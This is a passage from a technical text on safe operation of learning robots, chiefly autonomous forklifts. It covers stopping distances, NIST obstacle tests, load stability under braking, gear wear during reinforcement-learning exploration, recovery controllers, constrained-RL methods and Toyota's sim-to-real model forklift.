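Here $v$ is the speed, $t$ the combined reaction time of the scanner, controller and brake, and $a$ the deceleration once the brake acts. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, a truck moving at 2 metres a second travels 0.6 metres before it begins to slow and another 2 metres while braking, for a total of 2.6 metres. At 1 metre a second, it travels 0.3 metres before braking and 0.5 metres while braking, for a total of 0.8 metres. Doubling the speed here more than triples the stopping distance because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

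The same braking force slows a heavy truck less quickly than a light one. If a truck weighs 5,000 kilograms with its load and decelerates at 1 metre per second squared, it would decelerate at 1.25 without its 1,000-kilogram load. A wet floor might halve the loaded truck's deceleration to 0.5.

| Speed | Empty truck | Loaded truck | Loaded truck, wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.28 m | 0.40 m |
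| 1 m/s | 0.70 m | 0.80 m | 1.30 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.35 m | 1.58 m | 2.70 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.20 m | 2.60 m | 4.60 m |

A protective field just long enough for the empty truck at 2 metres a second is 40 centimetres too short when the truck is loaded, and more than 2 metres too short if the floor is also wet. Engineers therefore have to set the field for the worst conditions they expect or let the safety controller change it with the load.

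The distances start from the truck's foremost point, which on a forklift is usually the fork tips. NIST allowed for this when it tested a manned forklift with a scanner, as described in Material Handling & Logistics' *AGVs and Forklifts Gaining Sight for Safety* (2013). The forklift had a top speed of 1.7 metres a second and coasted to a stop when the scanner detected something. The team set the scanner's range to 5 metres, 4 for coasting and 1 for the forks. Designers may also add a margin for error. *An Analytic Model for Negative Obstacle Detection with Lidar* uses essentially the same formula for off-road vehicles and adds 2 metres, which is too much for most warehouse aisles.

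A long field does not help when someone steps out from behind a rack inside the stopping distance. If a person appears 1.5 metres ahead of the loaded truck at 2 metres a second, 0.9 metres remain when the brake begins to act, and the truck hits the person at about 1.5 metres a second with 55% of its kinetic energy left. At 1 metre a second, it would stop with 0.7 metres to spare. The truck's speed at a blind corner therefore matters even when the protective stop works perfectly, which is a good reason to set that speed by a fixed rule rather than by the learned policy.

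Tall loads and racking create many such corners, as MHW Magazine's *Warehouse automation brings fresh safety challenges as collision risks persist* reported in December 2026. The article's main source sells warning systems for them, but the article also cites advice from Britain's Health and Safety Executive to keep pedestrians and vehicles apart wherever reasonably practicable.

### NIST pushes a cylinder into the path

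B56.5 allows for collisions with people who step out at the last instant. Bostelman and colleagues wanted to measure how much a vehicle slows down before such a collision, so that the standard could include a requirement for these cases too.

The researchers programmed a driverless vehicle to drive in a straight line. Its scanner was 10 centimetres above the floor, and its stop zone was 2 metres long and 0.8 metres wide. The obstacle was a cylinder 7 centimetres across and 40 centimetres tall, a standard test piece that represents a human leg. When the vehicle was 1 metre away, a light beam triggered a signal and a researcher pushed the cylinder into its path with a long bar. A ceiling camera filmed the vehicle against a paper grid on the floor, and a laser measuring system checked the positions.

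The team compared two ways of stopping. In the simple one, the scanner cut the drive and the vehicle coasted, because it had no mechanical brake. In controlled braking, the vehicle's controller slowed it actively. The vehicle stopped in time with both methods when the cylinder stood still in its path from the start, but it hit the cylinder when the cylinder appeared late. The team used the deceleration distance to show how much energy the vehicle had lost. At 1 metre a second, this distance averaged 0.72 metres when coasting and 0.23 metres with controlled braking, a reduction of 68%.

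At the highest speed, which the paper gives as 1.2 metres a second in some places and 2 in others, controlled braking cut the distance by only 22%. The vehicle kept its speed for a while before it slowed. The researchers suspected either a mechanical delay or software that had calculated it could brake later. They did not establish which, but if it was the software, this would be a small example of why engineers distrust clever software in an emergency stop.

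The simple stop did badly in the experiment because nothing braked the vehicle, so the result should not count against separate stops in general. Bostelman and colleagues note that an electrical or mechanical brake might have done as well as controlled braking. The more useful finding is that a vehicle can lose much of its speed even when it cannot avoid a collision. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* (2017) likewise accepts that a vehicle will hit an obstacle that appears inside the stop zone, but says that detection should slow it as early as possible.

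NIST also found that the scanner could stop the vehicle unnecessarily. As the vehicle approached a shiny flat plate, reflections made the plate seem much closer than it was, and the vehicle repeatedly stopped and started. The standards for such sensors require them to shut down when a bright reflection blinds them. Shutting down is the safer way to fail, but each needless stop may bring a worker over to see what is wrong.

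### What passes above or below the beam

A scanner 10 centimetres above the floor can detect ankles, but not a ladder leaning across the aisle with its feet outside the truck's path, or another truck's forks raised to chest height. Bostelman and colleagues ran tests with both obstacles and with a flat plate hung above the floor. They painted the plate and a mock fork matt black to reflect little light.

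The low scanner could not have detected these objects. A second scanner, mounted to sweep a vertical slice, detected the ladder and the moving fork, and the vehicle stopped before touching them. This scanner detected the plate only when directly in line with it. Even four flat scanners left large gaps in front of the vehicle, including the whole region above a certain height. Three-dimensional sensors covered more of the space and detected the plate, the fork and a mannequin. The team recorded data from these sensors but did not connect them to the controls, and none of the sensors had a safety rating at the time.

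The truck's load can also extend beyond the protective field. ISO defines the truck's path as the area the truck and its load sweep, so a field drawn around the bare truck is too narrow for a wide crate. Widening the field helps in open areas, but in an aisle the wider field includes the racks on both sides, so the truck cannot move.

A scanner can miss low objects and drops in the floor because they lie below its beam. At a height of 10 centimetres, it would probably detect a whole pallet lying flat in the aisle but miss a single broken board, and the forklift would drive over the board with its load raised or lowered. It would also miss the edge of a loading dock, which reflects nothing at that height. *An Analytic Model for Negative Obstacle Detection with Lidar* simulates the detection of such drops, and its results suggest that tilting the sensor downwards only partly solves the problem.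 With the sensor 2 metres up, vehicles could detect a hole only at quite short range, and driving more slowly hardly extended that range because the viewing angle limited it.

Stopping the wheels also doesn't stop a badly seated pallet that is already sliding off. Seating a pallet badly would be a typical mistake for a policy still learning to pick up loads. A separate sensor that checked the load's position before the truck raised it would address that mistake more directly than any scanner aimed at the aisle.

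### When braking throws the load

A forklift that brakes hard for a person may drop its load on that person. *An Analytic Model for Negative Obstacle Detection with Lidar* uses a tyre friction coefficient of 0.65 for off-road vehicles, which would allow a deceleration of about 6.4 metres per second squared. Suppose a forklift had the same grip and carried a smooth wooden pallet on steel forks, with a friction coefficient of 0.2 between them. The pallet would start to slide forwards when the forklift's deceleration reached about 2 metres per second squared, less than a third of what the tyres would allow.

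The whole truck can also tip forwards over its front wheels. Treating it as a rigid body, it begins to tip at a deceleration of

$$a = g\,\frac{m_T x_T - m_L x_L}{m_T h_T + m_L h_L}$$

where $m_T$ and $m_L$ are the masses of truck and load, $x_T$ is how far the truck's centre of gravity lies behind the front axle, $x_L$ how far the load's lies in front of it, and $h_T$ and $h_L$ are their heights. Take the 4,000-kilogram truck with its centre of gravity 0.9 metres behind the axle and 0.6 metres up, and the 1,000-kilogram load 1 metre in front. With the load's centre at 0.8 metres, the truck would tip at about 8 metres per second squared. With the load at 6 metres, it would tip at about 3, and a real mast bends and sways, which lowers the figure further.

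The truck has to brake gently enough to keep its load in place, so its protective field has to be long enough for a gentle stop. At 2 metres per second, braking at 2 instead of 1 metre per second squared would shorten the stopping distance by a metre, but it would bring the smooth pallet to the point of sliding. ISO 3691-4 includes stability tests on a tilting platform as well as dynamic tests. ASTM's obstacle test, by contrast, measures only the vehicle and not the effect on the load's stability, according to the summary in AI Standards Hub's *Standard Test Method for Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* (2017). A truck could therefore do well in the ASTM test even if it braked hard enough to throw its load.

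Slowing early avoids much of this conflict. *An Improved Autonomous Emergency Braking Algorithm for AGVs* describes software that predicts which areas the vehicle will pass through and sorts obstacles by distance. The vehicle decelerates for a distant obstacle, stops gradually for a nearer one and stops at once for a very close one. Navigation software can do the early slowing, and a learned policy could be good at it, while the fixed stop remains as a backup. But the engineers would have to count how often the policy triggers the fixed stop, because fifty emergency stops a day with a high load would be harmful even if the vehicle never touched anyone.

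### Should AI be part of the stop?

Michael Bearman argues for a strict separation in *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, a July 2026 article he contributed to the workplace-safety magazine EHS Today. He accepts that technology makes warehouses more efficient and productive, and that AI can improve how they operate, but he objects to making AI responsible for safety.

The way engineers establish reliability strongly supports keeping the protective stop separate from learning. They can calculate how often a relay or a laser diode will fail, and a second channel will usually catch the failure. But a learned detector can fail to recognise a kneeling person in a reflective jacket even when no part is broken. It will miss the same image every time, and so will a second copy.

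The alternative is to measure the failure rate directly. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, the upper limit for level d, requires about three million hours without such a failure. A fleet of 600 trucks, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need a year to reach that total. Those hours would have to include enough people in unusual positions, and someone would have to notice every miss. The count would start again whenever the detector learned something new, so a detector that keeps learning in service could never complete the test.

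The case for learned perception is that the scanner detects when something is in its field but cannot distinguish a strip of plastic from a hand. In the Material Handling & Logistics article, NIST's Roger Bostelman describes an ideal forklift that would recognise people, even partly hidden ones, and slow or stop for them without stopping for every nearby obstacle. Such a truck would make fewer unnecessary stops and could also detect objects above the scanner's plane. Requiring the learned detector to meet level d tests its failures strictly, while the scanner's failure to detect anything at chest height is accepted without a test.

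Protective devices can use cameras. A document from the Bureau of Indian Standards covers devices that use stereo vision, in which two cameras measure distance from the difference between their images. It addresses known sources of error, such as repeating patterns in the background and interfering light. Because stereo vision relies on geometry, engineers can work out most of the conditions that cause errors and test each one. Nobody can draw up a comparable list of conditions for a detector trained on millions of pictures, and this is where advocates of learned perception have the most left to prove.

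Much of the dispute is about whether the learned detector may cancel a stop or only add one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of the people in a truck's way are outside the scanner's plane and that a learned camera system misses 2% of people. If either device can stop the truck and their misses are independent, the truck fails to react to 5% of 2%, or one person in a thousand. If the camera system can cancel the scanner's stop when it classifies an object as plastic, the truck will drive at some of the people the scanner detected. Letting the camera system only add stops keeps all the protection of the fixed stop, and the camera system then needs no performance level of its own as long as nobody relies on it to justify a shorter field or a higher speed.

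Bostelman's ideal forklift, which ignores harmless obstacles, needs the second arrangement. The benefit is real, but it depends on the detector being right when it concludes that nobody is there, and evidence for that judgement is the hardest to collect. Until someone can supply that evidence, the learned detector should be able to stop the truck but not keep it moving. Even this limited role needs tuning, because extra stops waste time and shake loads. The role would extend naturally to the restart. At the bottling plant, a camera that recognised a man under the forks could have held the truck still after the scanner's field had cleared.

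## Two walking robots that learned on real hardware

A protective stop can keep a learning robot away from people, but it does not keep the robot from breaking itself. Leo, a small two-legged robot at Delft University of Technology, could walk for more than eight hours with a programmed controller. When it tried to learn to walk from scratch, its gearboxes failed after about five minutes, as Meijdam reports in *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions* (2013).

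Schuitema designed and built Leo for research on reinforcement learning. According to Koryakovskiy's *Safer reinforcement learning for robotics* (2018), a boom keeps the robot from falling sideways and an arm helps it stand up again, so it can practise for hours on its own. Because the gearboxes were fragile, Schuitema had the learning program start with the behaviour of a programmed controller and improve it by trial and error. Later researchers at Delft asked how much of the damage came from the way the robot explored, and whether exploring differently would cause less.

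### Why random commands wear out gears

Meshing gears have a little play between their teeth, which engineers call backlash. In Leo's joints it is about 0.01 radians, or just over half a degree. When the motor reverses, its gear spins freely across this gap and strikes the opposite tooth. For a limb that is much harder to turn than the motor, Meijdam calculates the peak torque as

$$T_{\max} = T + \sqrt{T^2 + 2Tk\theta}$$

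where $T$ is the torque the motor applies, $k$ the stiffness of the joint and $\theta$ the gap. With the values from his test rig (3.2 newton metres, 264 newton metres per radian and 0.01 radians), the peak is 8.4 newton metres, more than two and a half times what the motor applies.

A gear tooth survives far fewer blows as the stress on it rises. With Meijdam's figures for aluminium, halving the stress lets a tooth survive about 14 times as many blows. Each blow uses up a fraction of the gear's life, and his model predicts failure when the fractions add up to one.

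Random exploration produces many blows. About 30 times a second, Leo's program chose one of seven voltage levels for each motor: three forwards, three backwards and zero. If it chose independently at random, 18 of the 49 possible pairs of successive choices would have opposite signs. There would be about eleven reversals a second in every joint, most of which would do nothing to help the robot walk.

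### Smoother commands and more falls

The obvious remedy is to make the commands smoother. In *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning*, Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues (2017) compared nine ways of choosing actions, with 50 simulated learning runs for each. They counted falls separately from gear wear because a fall can damage the whole robot.

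Meijdam developed the small-step method, in which each voltage may differ from the previous one by at most one level. Going from forwards to backwards then takes at least two decisions, or four from full power, so the motor reverses less often and less violently. A variant allows changes of two levels.

Another method adds drifting noise to the action that currently looks best:

$$n_k = n_{k-1} - \theta n_{k-1} + \sigma g_k$$

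The disturbance $n_k$ equals the previous one, pulled slightly towards zero with strength $\theta$, plus a small random change $\sigma g_k$. With the team's values, its typical size would settle at almost 5 volts, out of a maximum of 10.7, and a disturbance would take about half a minute to fade. It therefore pushes a joint in one direction for a long time instead of shaking it.

| Method | Predicted gears worn out | Falls | Walking score |
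|---|---|---|---|
| Always the action that looks best | 69 | 1,984 | 1,908 |
| 5% random actions | 79 | 3,529 | 2,109 |
| Drifting noise in 5% of actions | 63 | 2,098 | 2,012 |
| Small steps | 1.9 | 5,099 | 1,824 |
| Steps of up to two levels | 4.9 | 2,962 | 1,930 |
| Drifting noise all the time | 58 | 15,919 | 3,501 |
| Drifting noise and small steps | 2.9 | 12,435 | 2,811 |

Small steps cut the predicted gear wear more than 40-fold compared with 5% random actions, but the robot fell 1,570 more times. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that a robot about to fall may need to reverse a motor at once, which the small-step rule forbids. The variant with larger steps caused far fewer falls and more wear, which supports this explanation. Meijdam's own simulation of Leo, with 15 runs per method, had found no significant difference in falls, though he switched back to ordinary exploration halfway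 through.

Constant drifting noise produced the best walking and the most falls, both by a wide margin. Pushing a joint the same way for many steps moves the robot into positions that brief jitter would never reach, and some of them end in a fall. The gait the robot learned also lifted the legs high and brought the feet down at 0.87 metres a second, compared with 0.66 for random actions. The wear figures do not include those impacts.

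None of the methods minimised both kinds of damage, but drifting noise in 5% of actions caused about 40% fewer falls than random actions, with no clear loss elsewhere. The team therefore advises against using random actions on real robots. Lupu and colleagues did use them on their four-legged robot, but it had oversized motors. The choice among the other methods depends on which parts break easily. Small steps suit Leo's aluminium gears, while for a robot with steel gears and a fragile body, more jitter is acceptable if it means fewer falls. A forklift is probably closer to the second case, since a worn gearbox costs less than a load dropped from a height.

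### What happened to real gearboxes

The comparison took place entirely in simulation, because experiments on Leo would have kept damaging it. The hardware evidence comes from Meijdam, who attached a 500-gram weight to a motor of the type Leo uses and sent the motor random voltages 20 times a second. Three gearboxes broke after 3.1 to 3.7 hours. When he let the voltage change by only one level at a time, two gearboxes were still working when he ended the tests after more than 17 hours.

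The difference is large enough to show that limiting jitter protects gears, even in a sample of only five gearboxes. The tests also cast doubt on the simulated wear figures. Meijdam's model had predicted that random voltages would break a gearbox in about five minutes, which was roughly 40 times too short. His motor ran at a higher voltage than Leo's and had a stiffer joint, so it should have failed sooner. Since it lasted over three hours, he concluded that random motion contributes little to Leo's five-minute failures. Falls and footsteps are more likely causes.

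Koryakovskiy and colleagues nevertheless attribute the five minutes to large, rapid changes in motor torque. Their simulation, which uses the same kind of fatigue model, puts the first failure at 4.4 minutes for random actions, but the close match may well be a coincidence. The gear counts are useful for ranking the methods but are probably much too high as forecasts. If falls do most of the damage to the gearboxes too, a method that reduces gear damage from jitter but adds 1,570 falls could break more of Leo's gearboxes than before.

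A real pendulum learned to swing itself upright significantly faster with Meijdam's small-step method, which makes commands smoother, than with the standard method. He calculated that the small-step method would double the life of a gearbox like Leo's, but he did not run the pendulum long enough to break a gearbox.

### Google's robot and its recovery controller

Smoother exploration changes how a robot fails but doesn't limit how often it fails. According to Koryakovskiy, engineers can formally guarantee safe learning in only a few cases. They must be able to predict the results of bad actions or have a backup policy that can return the system to a safe state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, describes how a Google team combined a form of prediction with a backup policy on a real four-legged robot.

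The robot had two policies. The learner tried to improve at a task, and a *recovery controller*, trained to regain stability as fast as possible, took over when the robot was about to fall. Both policies chose things like stepping frequency and foot positions, and a conventional controller worked out the motor torques, so the learner's actions were already much gentler than Leo's random voltages.

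The team defined a set of danger states $D$ in which the robot is close to falling, for instance because its body is too low or tilts too far, but the recovery controller can still save it. They first calculated where the feet had to be for a recovery to work, then adjusted the set on the real robot while a random policy controlled it (Yang, 2022, *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*).

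The robot switches between the policies by a fixed rule:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{rec}}(s_t) & \text{if } s_t \in D \\ \pi_{\text{rec}}(s_t) & \text{if } a_{t-1} \text{ came from } \pi_{\text{rec}} \text{ and some } \hat{s}_{t+1},\dots,\hat{s}_{t+w} \in D \\ \pi_{\text{learn}}(s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first line switches control to the recovery controller as soon as the robot enters a danger state. The second keeps the recovery controller in control if any of the next $w$ states, $\hat{s}$, would be dangerous were the learner to act. A simplified physics model predicts these states. Without this check, the learner would get control back at the edge of the danger set, re-enter the set at once and lose control again, so it would hardly learn anything.

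The rule uses prediction only for handing control back. The takeover depends on the current state alone, so the danger set has to begin early enough to give the recovery controller time to act. That is manageable for a small robot that can put a foot down quickly, but a heavy truck needs far more warning.

The team tested three tasks on the real robot, for a total of 115 minutes:

- When learning to walk with less energy, the robot never fell. It became 34% more efficient, and the share of time under the recovery controller dropped from 20% to almost zero.
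- When learning a "catwalk" with its left and right feet close together, it also never fell. The final gap between the feet was 9 centimetres, 40.9% narrower than normal.
- When learning to balance on two diagonal legs, it fell four times. It managed up to four jumps in a row, compared with one before the real-world training. The recovery controller's share fell only from 82.5% to 67.5%.

The first two policies had no prior training, while the balancing policy had already been trained in simulation. After each attempt, the robot walked back to its starting position by itself. If a warehouse robot could do the same, nobody would have to approach it to reset it.

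These are good results for real hardware, but 115 minutes is a short test. Even if the two tasks without falls had taken up all of it, a robot that falls once every 38 minutes on average would still have had a 5% chance of not falling. For a system with linear dynamics, the team's theorem bounds how far errors in the physics model can make the robot stray from its target path, but it does not bound how often the robot falls. Yang acknowledges that the theory leaves out non-linear dynamics and uncertainty about the environment, and that the team tuned parts of the switching rule by hand.

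### A budget for harm or a limit at every step

The most common way to put safety into the mathematics is to give harm its own score, separate from the reward, and limit its average:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

The reward $r_t$ and the discount $\gamma$ are as before, $c_t$ is the harm at step $t$ (usually called the cost), $d$ is the budget, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many trials. Yang and colleagues define their problem this way and require the limit to hold throughout training, not just at the end. Keeping the scores separate prevents the policy from making up for a collision by moving pallets faster.

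But a limit on the average still allows accidents. Suppose a collision counts as 1 and ends the trial, and the limit is an average of 0.01 per trial. Without discounting, the robot can collide 100 times in 10,000 trials and still meet the limit. The forklift in the earlier invented example did damage only 20 times in 10,000 attempts, so it would have met this limit easily without any safety method.

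Discounting loosens the limit further. If $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 100 counts as only 0.37, so about 273 of them fit into the same budget. Engineers can choose a much smaller budget, such as one collision in 10,000 trials, but showing with 95% confidence that a policy meets it takes about 30,000 trials without a collision, or 1,500 hours at three minutes each. The policy would also have to stay unchanged during the test.

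The alternative is to require that a measured quantity stay within its limit at every step:

$$c(s_t) \le C \quad \text{for every } t$$

The quantity could be a motor's temperature or a fork's distance from a rack. This rule does not allow even one violation in 10,000 trials. An average limit is reasonable for scuffed pallets and missed insertions, because a site can tolerate a few of them, but it is a poor way to protect people's feet.

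### Correcting a command before the machine obeys it

Dalal and colleagues aim for an every-step limit by changing unsafe commands as little as possible. Their method relies on a simple prediction of how a command $a$ changes the measured quantity:

$$c(s_{t+1}) \approx c(s_t) + g(s_t)^\top a$$

The vector $g$ contains one number for each part of the command, such as speed or steering, and gives its effect on the danger. A neural network estimates these numbers from the current state. If the predicted value is above the limit $C$, the method replaces the command with the closest one that meets it:

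$$a^* = a - \lambda g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{c(s_t) + g^\top a - C}{g^\top g}\right)$$

When the original command is safe, $\lambda$ is zero and the command stays the same. Otherwise, the correction mostly changes the parts of the command that contribute most to the danger. The calculation takes three lines of code.

Suppose a forklift is 0.4 metres from a rack and must stay at least 0.2 metres away. Let $c$ be minus the distance, so that larger values mean closer. Then $c = -0.4$ and the limit is $C = -0.2$. The policy sets the speed every half second, so each metre a second of speed brings the forklift half a metre closer and $g = 0.5$. If the policy outputs 0.8 metres a second, the forklift would touch the rack. The formula gives $\lambda = 0.2/0.25 = 0.8$ and a corrected speed of $0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ metres a second, which brings the forklift to exactly 0.2 metres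 from the rack.

The example assumes that the truck changes speed instantly. A loaded truck at 2 metres a second needs about 2.6 metres to stop, so a correction based on a half-second prediction comes far too late. Dalal and colleagues allow for inertia by setting their limits slightly inside the true boundary. This works when a few steps are enough to correct an error, but a forklift would need a margin that grows with its speed and load.

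The method stayed within every limit during learning in simulated tasks, where an object had to stay away from the edges of a region. But the team first had to collect data for the network that estimates $g$, using 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task. An episode ended whenever the object broke a limit, so violations could and presumably did happen before the main learning began. On a real machine, engineers could use records of normal operation instead, but those would contain few near misses, where the estimates matter most.

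The formula also assumes that only one limit matters at a time and that some safe command exists. Both assumptions can fail when a forklift brakes. It may need to decelerate at 3 metres per second squared to avoid a rack, but a smooth pallet starts to slide on its forks at about 2, so no correction can satisfy both limits.

### What the 2026 methods add

Wendl and colleagues address the problem of late takeovers. Their program, which falls back on a cautious older policy when the harm budget is at risk, lets the learner carry out an action only if

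$$\sum_{\tau<t} \gamma^\tau c_\tau + \gamma^t Q(s_t, a_t) < d$$

The sum is the harm so far, and $Q$ is the pessimistic estimate of the harm to come. Several neural networks predict what the action will do, and the estimate rises where their predictions differ. As the robot collects data, the predictions differ less, so the older policy takes over less often. The learner does its riskier practice inside the learned model, where an attempt ends as soon as the older policy would have taken over.

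The team tested this on a real remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions a second and had to get past three tyres. Over five runs, the car roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy and stayed within the harm budget throughout. The starting policy came from a physics simulator, so the experiment also shows that a policy from an imperfect simulator can serve as the cautious one. However, the proof relies on the strong assumption that, from every state the learner might reach, the cautious policy causes no more expected harm than the best policy the budget allows.

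*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a different form of pessimism. The program draws many possible models of how the machine behaves and accepts a policy only if its average harm stays within a slightly reduced limit in all of them. If at least one model is close to reality, the policy is also safe on the real machine.

This can take a very large number of models. If each model is close enough with probability $p$, the program needs about $\ln(0.05)/\ln(1-p)$ of them to include a close one with 95% confidence. If a model has an even chance of being right about each quantity that describes the robot, the program needs about 3,100 models for ten quantities and more than three million for twenty. Vignola and colleagues observe that far fewer are enough in practice, but with fewer models the formal guarantee no longer applies.

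They also tested their method on a real race car, in three runs. The car started with recorded data from real drives, improved on its first policy and stayed within the limit. A version that relied on the average prediction caused more harm during training. Harm was measured as the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, so a light touch counted for less than a crash. That measure would suit a forklift too. The car's program used neural networks, but the proof covers a different kind of model, called a Gaussian process.

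Their method requires each policy to gather a minimum amount of new information, and exploration ends when no safe policy can do so. A warehouse could use this rule directly, as a reason to freeze the policy at that point instead of letting it experiment indefinitely. Both race-car methods still limit only average harm, and both learn in separate attempts with resets, which Vignola and colleagues admit are hard to arrange in practice.

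When a recovery controller intervened, Google's program recorded the action the learner had proposed alongside the result of the recovery controller's action, and subtracted a penalty. In some learning algorithms, this means the learner gets credit or blame for the recovery controller's actions. *SafeExplorer* corrects this by adjusting the learner's choices only at the steps the learner controlled, while still counting the reward from the whole attempt.

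In simulation, the robots fell less often during training than with a standard algorithm, by a factor of 255 for a two-legged runner, 43 for a four-legged body called Ant and 21 for a model of a commercial four-legged robot. These figures assume a working recovery controller and leave out any failures it took to create one. On Ant, 8.7% of the controller's interventions still ended in a fall. The paper also treats the recovery controller as part of the finished robot, so a company could not remove it after training. The method does not guarantee safety at every step of training, because nobody can do that without knowing how the robot will respond to its actions.

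### What an unstable load would require

None of these experiments involved a forklift with a raised load. Google's method is probably the best starting point for that case, because it has worked on real hardware and its rule is simple enough to inspect. The method would still need a danger set that sensors can recognise, a reasonably accurate model and a recovery that works.

A walking robot can measure its own height and tilt, which are strong signs of whether it is about to fall. It is hard to tell from a forklift's speed and position whether its pallet is secure, because two trucks can have identical readings while one carries a well-seated pallet and the other a pallet with a broken board. The forklift would need sensors that measure the weight on each fork and any movement of the load, and engineers would have to show that these sensors detect trouble in time.

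An accurate model is harder to build for a forklift than for a walking robot because the load changes with every job. A walking robot's body stays much the same between trials, but a forklift may carry a crate of tiles and then a half-full tank whose contents slosh. A model trained on a thousand crates may make a confident but wrong prediction about the first tank. Comparing several models helps only if their predictions for the tank differ, and they may not differ if the models were trained on the same crates. The forklift could weigh and gently test each load before raising it, or treat every unfamiliar load as the worst one it might carry.

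Recovery is the hardest part. Suppose a truck brakes at 3 metres per second squared, but friction with the forks can slow the pallet at only 2. The pallet then accelerates forwards along the forks at 1 metre per second squared. If the recovery controller takes 0.3 seconds to react, the pallet has by then moved 4.5 centimetres and is sliding at 0.3 metres per second. To stop the slide, the controller must release the brake, and the pallet slides another 2 centimetres or so before it comes to rest on the forks. Releasing the brake could be dangerous, though, because the truck may be braking for somebody in front of it.

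A recovery controller must therefore never be able to cancel a protective stop, even to save the load. A fixed speed limit has to keep the truck slow enough that gentle braking is sufficient.

Once a load starts to topple from a high mast, the controller may be unable to stop it. The simplest solution is to let the forklift explore only where recovery is easy. With a 1,000-kilogram load no more than 5 centimetres off the floor, the forklift can respond to almost any mistake by setting the load down. At that height the load has about 490 joules of potential energy, compared with 59,000 at 6 metres. A fixed height limit in the lift's controls would keep the load low at every step, whatever the learned policy commanded. Within that height, it would be acceptable to limit only the average number of splintered boards and failed insertions, as long as people stayed clear of the forks. The forklift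 would learn less about high stacking this way, and would have to practise that in simulation or in a hall with nobody inside.

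## Toyota's model forklift that learned in simulation

Toyota Central R&D Labs, a research company in the Toyota group, trained a small forklift in a simulator before testing it on real pallets. The forklift is a 1/14-scale model, 31 centimetres long and 10 wide, so its mistakes hardly matter. It has front-wheel drive, rear-wheel steering and hydraulic forks, like a full-size counterbalance truck, the common type with a heavy weight at the back to offset the load in front. In an experiment posted in December 2024 and published in 2025, the model learned by trial and error to approach a pallet. In a second experiment, from November 2026, it learned to unload a truck by copying recorded runs. The researchers want to use the method on a full-size forklift, but both experiments used the small one.

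### A reward for careful driving

*Visual-Based Forklift Learning System Enabling Zero-Shot Sim2Real Without Real-World Data* describes the first experiment. A ready-made image-recognition network condensed each picture from the two side cameras to 512 numbers. The policy used these numbers, along with the forklift's speed, rate of turn and recent commands, to set the throttle and steering 15 times a second.

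A simulator tracks the exact position of every object, so the team could score each step in a way that would be difficult in a real warehouse:

$$R_+ = \frac{\alpha_1}{r_d} + \frac{\alpha_2}{r_{cd}} + \frac{\alpha_3}{r_{c\psi}} + \alpha_4 r_g$$

Here $r_d$ is the distance from the forks to the pallet, $r_{cd}$ is their distance from a smooth curve leading to it, and $r_{c\psi}$ is the angle between the forks and that curve. The bonus $r_g$ is 1 when the forks reach the pallet position and 0 otherwise, and the $\alpha$s are weights. Halving the distance to the pallet doubles the first term, so the reward for moving closer grows as the forklift nears the pallet.

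The team subtracted points when the pallet moved faster than about a centimetre a second, when the forklift drove faster than 7 centimetres a second, and when a command differed sharply from the previous one. A forklift that never moved would avoid all three penalties, so the team added a fourth for standing still far from the pallet. The policy received only what the real model's cameras and speed measurements could provide, not the exact positions.

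Once the forklift had stopped, a separate program decided whether to lift the pallet. It had to recognise failed approaches, and the simulator supplied pictures of them without damaging any goods. On the physical model, the program judged nine of the ten approaches correctly. Its one error came when the forks had entered on only one side, a mistake that could cause a full-size truck to drop its load.

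### Practising in many slightly wrong worlds

A policy can come to depend on details that are true only in simulation, such as the precise shade of the floor. The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, which changes the simulator's settings from trial to trial and trains the policy to do well on average across them:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The symbol $\xi$ stands for the settings, such as light and colour, and $\mathbb{E}_\xi$ for the average over them. A policy that relies on one shade of grey scores badly in most of the simulated worlds. If the settings vary widely enough, the policy should handle the real world as one more variation.

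The Toyota team varied the colours of the floor, the pallet and the load by up to 20%. The light's brightness ranged from 100 to 100,000 lumens, and its colour from candle-like orange to bluish white. The team also varied the measured speed and the forklift's response to each command by up to 10%. They built the virtual room from design drawings, without photographing the real one, and included the real room's fluorescent lamps because reflections can mislead a camera. The phrase "without real-world data" in the paper's title refers only to the training data, since the team tuned the simulated drive to respond like the real one.

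The list does not include floor friction, the weight of the load or broken pallets. Leaving them out is probably fine for a toy-sized truck on a clean floor, but a full-size forklift would encounter variation in all three.

### Six successes in ten

The team then ran the policy on the real model with no further training. It succeeded in six of ten trials, and successful approaches took 6.5 seconds on average. After three minutes' practice, three people drove the same model by joystick, using only the camera pictures and speed readings.

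| Driver | Successes in 10 | Average time of a successful approach |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 6 | 6.5 s |
| Man A | 5 | 7.7 s |
| Man B | 4 | 17.2 s |
| Man C | 9 | 24.5 s |

The table does not show that the policy drives as well as a person. The policy succeeded in six of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The people were beginners on this machine, and their test was easier because they only had to get the forks two-thirds of the way in. The best of them was also the slowest because he kept stopping to study the pictures, but a warehouse would readily accept the extra 18 seconds to get his success rate.

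The experiment shows that a policy trained without real images could steer a real machine into a pallet more often than not. Its 40% failure rate is far too high for warehouse work, but training caused no real collisions.

### Learning to unload by copying

Unloading a truck is a longer job, and the reward would have to cover every stage and every choice. Oishi and Ito (2026), in *Integration of Vision-Language-Action Control for Autonomous Forklift Unloading*, considered such a reward too hard to design, so they dropped trial and error for this task. They started from a publicly available vision-language-action model trained on web data and recordings of robot arms. A forklift with a camera on each side resembles an arm with cameras at its wrist, and both pick things up and put them down.

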